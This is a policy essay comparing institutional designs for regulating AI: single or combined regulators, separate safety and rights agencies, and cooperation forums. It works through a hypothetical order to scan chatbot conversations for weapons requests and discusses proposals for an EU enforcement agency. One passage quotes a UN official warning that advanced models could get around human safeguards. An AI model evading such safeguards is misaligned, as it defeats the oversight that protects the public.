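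Companies show an institute their unreleased models more readily when it cannot fine them, and the British institute gets much of its access that way. But a company can withdraw that access, and is most likely to do so when it expects bad results. The AI Office is the main exception, since it has safety specialists and can also fine a developer or restrict a model. But it lacks the independence that the GDPR gives even the smallest data protection authority.

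## Four ways to organise the work

Most safety institutes can test models but not stop them, while data protection authorities can stop a product but have few people who could test one. A legislature could bring testing, enforcement and independence together in four main ways:

- Single board: one regulator whose board makes every decision, under a law that ranks its duties.
- Two divisions: one regulator with separate safety and rights divisions, each with its own budget, and a rights commissioner who can block a safety decision or refer it to a tribunal.
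- Two agencies: a safety agency and a rights agency that must consult each other, with a named tiebreaker for disagreements.
- Safety body and forum: a specialist safety body that meets the existing rights authorities in a forum.

Only the single board and the two divisions would be combined regulators.

### The case for one regulator

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights is the most prominent advocate of a single regulator. The best argument for its proposal is that British regulators, as the committee points out, cannot test an AI system before release or keep a dangerous one off the market. British law mostly applies once somebody uses a system, and it puts the responsibility on the user rather than the designer.

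A body with those powers would need expensive testers, and a government would most likely pay for them out of fear of catastrophe. If the body dealt only with safety, nobody would have to check for discrimination while the developer could still fix it cheaply. Equality and privacy authorities would get involved only after release and would have to ask for documents. A combined regulator would let rights inspectors in at the same time as safety inspectors. It would also give job applicants rejected by an algorithm one place to complain.

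Others make parts of this case. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or stop advanced models from getting around human safeguards (Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)). In *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, the civil society group ECNL asked the British committee for an independent agency to assess AI continuously, under rules that cover every sector. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, cited the medicines regulator as a precedent at a hearing that Computer Weekly reported. But a medicines regulator has one main duty, to protect patients' health, so the precedent supports a single check before release better than it supports combining two duties.

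The regulators at that hearing preferred a coordinating body to a super-regulator. They know the work, but they would also lose powers to a new regulator. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports that most contributors to a 2020 review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life had also thought a single AI regulator impractical, because it would overlap with existing bodies. That objection is strong for AI in banks or hospitals, which already have regulators, but weak for testing a general-purpose model before release, which no British regulator has the power to do.

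### One scanning order, four procedures

Suppose the police discover that a man has used a popular chatbot to work out how to grow a dangerous bacterium. He failed and nobody was hurt, but the provider noticed nothing. Safety staff now want every provider with more than 10 million users to scan all conversations for requests for detailed help with biological or chemical weapons. Human reviewers would read what the software flagged and report the worst cases to the police.

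The time limits in this table are only suggestions.

| Question | Single board | Two divisions | Two agencies | Safety body and forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | The board, by majority | The head of safety, unless the rights commissioner blocks the order or refers it to a tribunal | The safety agency, or a judge if the rights agency objects | The safety body |
| How soon? | 2 days | 4 days, or 14 with a referral | 7 days, or 10 with a judge | 2 days |
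| On what evidence? | The safety staff's file | The same file and a rights assessment | A published opinion from each agency | The safety body's file, which rights authorities may not see |
| Who can object? | Providers and users' groups, in court | The same, and the rights commissioner beforehand | The same, and the rights agency beforehand | Providers and users' groups in court, and rights authorities under their own laws |
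| Who hears the appeal? | One court | One court | A higher court, if a judge decided | Possibly two courts, one for each law |

Users' groups need a right to object under every design, because most users will never know that software has flagged them.

Whoever decides must know whether the scan would have caught this man and how often it flags innocent people, who would greatly outnumber the dangerous ones. The safety staff want the order and the providers may not, so an outsider should measure the error rate. A Californian law of September 2026 lets the state approve independent organisations that evaluate AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that such organisations should check systems against set criteria but not decide which risks justify government action. They also argue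 that each finding should apply only to the conditions tested, so good results in English would not justify scanning conversations in Polish.

The scope of an audit also matters. Illinois will require yearly catastrophic-risk audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor limited to that risk might count the weapons requests a scanner caught but not the virologists it wrongly flagged.

A single board could act fastest, but ranking its duties would give it only limited guidance. If preventing mass death always came first, the board would have to approve any scan that reduced the risk even slightly, however many innocent people it flagged, while always putting privacy first would require it to reject even an excellent scanner. Legislators would probably avoid both results by requiring scans to be "necessary and proportionate", which would leave the board to weigh the two duties and use the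 ranking only in close cases. Poland's commission can already weigh danger to life and to rights in one urgent decision.

If the regulator has two divisions, much depends on whether the commissioner can block the scanning order or only refer it to a tribunal. A commissioner who blocked a scan shortly before an attack would get all the blame, so few would dare to use the power. Referring the order is easier because a judge then shares the responsibility. While the tribunal decides, providers could run a narrower scan and report nobody to the police without a court's permission.

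The EU's border agency, Frontex, shows how such an official can fail. Its fundamental rights officer can advise the director to stop an operation but cannot stop it. The director, Fabrice Leggeri, resigned in 2022 after the EU's anti-fraud office investigated the agency. The investigators found that managers had kept the officer from seeing information about possible abuses against migrants. A rights commissioner would therefore need a legal right to see every safety file, and a power they could use without the head of safety's agreement.

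Two agencies need a tiebreaker, or the duty to consult will only cause delay. A minister could decide quickly but would have a political interest in looking tough after an incident, while a judge would be more impartial but would know less about weapons. Under British law, a minister approves a warrant to intercept communications, and a judge must normally approve it too. In an urgent case against a particular target, interception can begin at once but must stop if a judge does not approve it within three working days. A scanning order could work the same way, but because it would affect millions of people rather than a few suspects, the judge would need evidence about the error rate as well as the threat.

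A safety body linked to other regulators by a forum could also decide in two days, but its order might not last. A data protection authority that thought the scan unlawful could order a provider to stop it, and the provider would then have to disobey one of the regulators until the courts settled the conflict. Britain's current arrangement would be weaker still, because the AI Security Institute could only ask providers to scan. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the country's protection against frontier AI.

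### What cooperation forums have achieved

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, now in its sixth year, is the usual model for linking regulators. It brings together the authorities for data protection, communications, competition and financial services. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) calls it successful, citing the joint priorities it publishes each year and the influence of its research on recommendations for regulating quantum computing. Its plan for 2026–27 covers AI agents and cybersecurity. From April 2024 it ran a one-year pilot in which a company could get one informal answer from all four regulators.

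These results are useful, but they don't show that a forum can settle a dispute when one member wants to order something that another wants to forbid. Neither the AI Security Institute nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission is among the four members, so the forum would not bring together both sides of the scanning dispute. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a central statutory body that would lead the forum, fill gaps between regulators and make sure they had enough money. This would add a coordinator with some authority without merging the regulators.

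Dutch regulators have gone further in one respect. They warn each other when a new investigation begins and hold joint meetings with companies, according to the EDPS. With such a warning, the data protection authority in the scanning case would learn about the order on the first day, but it might still not be able to read the file.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EDPS, described this obstacle in January 2026 while promoting the Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, a forum for the EU's digital regulators. Regulators often lack a legal basis to exchange information, even when they are investigating the same conduct by the same company. The forum would have a permanent secretariat, and members would join only the discussions that concerned them. He acknowledged that the forum would not be enough by itself and suggested that legislators might later create an independent central body to keep the rules consistent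 (Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0*). His office launched the first version almost ten years earlier, and the new one still has no basis in law.

In July 2026 the EDPB asked the Commission to propose a law that would let regulators share information, including confidential information. Its chair argues that this would give regulators legal certainty and make enforcement more coherent (Talus, in *EDPB high level meeting in Dublin further deepens consistency and enforcement cooperation*). Such a law matters more for AI than for most subjects because a safety file may contain private conversations, trade secrets and test results that could help an attacker. Without access to this material, a rights authority can object to a scan only in general terms.

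Sharing information between agencies has its own risks. A company may show a safety institute less if the institute can pass its findings to an authority that can fine the company. People who complain to a privacy authority may also not want security staff to read their complaints. A law that allows sharing should therefore list who may see each kind of file and for what purpose, and forbid any other use.

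### The plan for an EU enforcement agency

Zenner and Koomen would start with a forum because it is cheap and hard to oppose. It would open in 2027, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as its secretariat. The Commission would chair it without a vote, and its members would be the existing European boards for data protection, AI, online platforms and other digital subjects. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights would only be an observer, so privacy would be better represented than equality.

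The second step would create a Digital Enforcement Agency in the EU's 2028–2034 budget by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages funding programmes and has no enforcement powers over companies. Zenner and Koomen chose it partly because nobody has much interest in defending it as it is.

The new agency would supervise some 20 to 24 companies with 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's enforcement teams. The Commission would still decide which companies and models the strictest rules covered, and the agency would investigate and fine the companies. One of its four teams, with about 140 people, would handle both general-purpose AI models and data processing. It could take over a cross-border GDPR case, but only if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had failed. For the largest companies, the agency would therefore be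 close to a combined regulator, with a single board to settle any conflict.

The plan would correct several weaknesses of the AI Office. Senior Commission officials could not become board members straight from their posts, and the Commission could not cut the agency's budget by itself. Companies would pay fees, and each stage of a case would have a deadline. If the agency missed a deadline and did not put it right, an appeal board could set a binding date. But the deadlines would follow the 12 to 15 months that the EU has set for GDPR cases, so the agency would need a separate emergency procedure for a scanning order. Its leaders could also seek a second five-year term, which would weaken their independence.

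Opposition has stopped similar ideas before. EU institutions and national governments have been reluctant to give up powers, and governments have not wanted to pay for an expensive new body, according to Euronews (2026). Converting an existing agency reduces the problem of cost more than the reluctance to give up powers. But there is some political interest. Ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025.

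Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) supports an independent agency for online platforms but not yet for AI. It argues that AI law is changing too fast, and that the Commission would lose the expertise it needs to write new rules. Zenner and Koomen reply that the law will be more settled by the next budget period. They have the better argument on timing, because a new agency takes years to build. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, their main model, expects to be fully operational about four years after its founding law, so an AI agency founded in 2028 might not be fully working until 2032. The objection about expertise is harder to answer, since most of the agency's staff would come from the Commission. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider by August 2029 whether a separate agency is needed.

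CERRE, a think tank whose members include some of the companies that such an agency would supervise, describes a similar choice for the whole Commission in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025). The Commission could keep its roles in separate teams or, more ambitiously, split into a political executive, a regulator and an agency for competition and industrial policy.

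### The Meroni doctrine

EU law also limits how much an agency may decide. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice held that European institutions could delegate only clearly defined executive powers to an agency, not wide discretion that amounted to making policy.

The court relaxed this rule in 2014. Britain had challenged an EU agency's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) during a financial emergency. The court upheld the power because the law set conditions for using it and judges could review each decision. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority, founded in 2024, can supervise financial groups directly and fine them.

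An EU agency could therefore probably order chatbot providers to scan conversations if the law set the conditions, which might include a documented incident, a maximum false-alarm rate and an end date. The agency probably could not decide for itself how many innocent people's conversations it was worth reading to prevent an attack, because that is a policy choice. The Meroni doctrine would push legislators to set that limit in public. This would slow the agency down when a new threat did not fit the conditions, but it would protect users from a regulator that gradually accepted more false alarms.

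### Does an independent agency remove the pressure?

Bruegel uses a game to argue that an independent agency would make American trade threats pointless. Suppose the EU gains 3 from enforcing a rule and loses 5 in a trade war. If Washington is certain to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with 3 − 5 = −2 and giving way leaves it with 0, so the Commission gives way. But if an agency will enforce the rule whatever happens, retaliation achieves nothing and hurts the United States too, so Washington has no reason to retaliate.

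The argument works only if politicians cannot stop the agency. The US government could instead press politicians to change the law or cut the agency's budget, and the EU's legislators have already undone an order against Europol. Bruegel itself notes that the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation of X, even though British ministers do not control the regulator. An agency would make a quick political deal in a single case much harder, but it would not end the pressure.

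### The designs on five points

| Point | Single board | Two divisions | Two agencies | Safety body and forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Weak if ministers can overrule safety decisions | Good if parliament appoints the rights commissioner | Strongest, because the law can treat each agency differently | Good for rights authorities, often weak for the safety body |
| Money | Complaints and testing compete | Separate budgets protect both | Separate budgets, but some duplicated work | Existing shortages remain |
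| Cross-border reach | One contact for foreign regulators | One contact | Two contacts | Many contacts |
| Conflicting duties | Quick but easy to hide | Visible if referrals are public | Visible but slower | Often unresolved |
| Resistance to pressure | One group of leaders can trade cases | The commissioner can hold out | Pressure on one agency need not affect the other | Rights authorities can hold out, but each is small |

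Each of these designs requires independence in practice as well as on paper. Research reviewed by Bruegel found that competition authorities work better when they are independent, but that the benefit disappears if governments keep control in practice. A rights commissioner whom the head of safety could dismiss would have no more protection from dismissal than an ordinary employee.

Separate budgets help only if they are large enough. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, according to Computer Weekly, and inflation has since cut its value by about a third. If the commission joined a forum, its existing staff would have more meetings to attend. Two agencies could avoid some duplication by sharing a testing laboratory, as long as each could order its own tests.

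A regulator's reach across borders depends more on where it is than on which design it follows. An EU member state could not give a new combined regulator the AI Office's job of supervising general-purpose models, or let it ignore the lead authority in a GDPR case. Britain has more freedom, but a British order would mainly cover services offered in Britain. If the man with the bacterium had used a foreign provider that did not serve the regulator's country, none of the four designs would have helped without cooperation from abroad.

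The pressure to tolerate false alarms would continue after a scanning order was approved, and a single board would have little reason to reopen its own decision. With two agencies, or one regulator with two divisions, somebody who had not requested the order could review it. The order could lapse after 90 days unless the agency or division responsible for civil liberties had seen the number of false alarms and either agreed to a renewal or taken the case to a judge.
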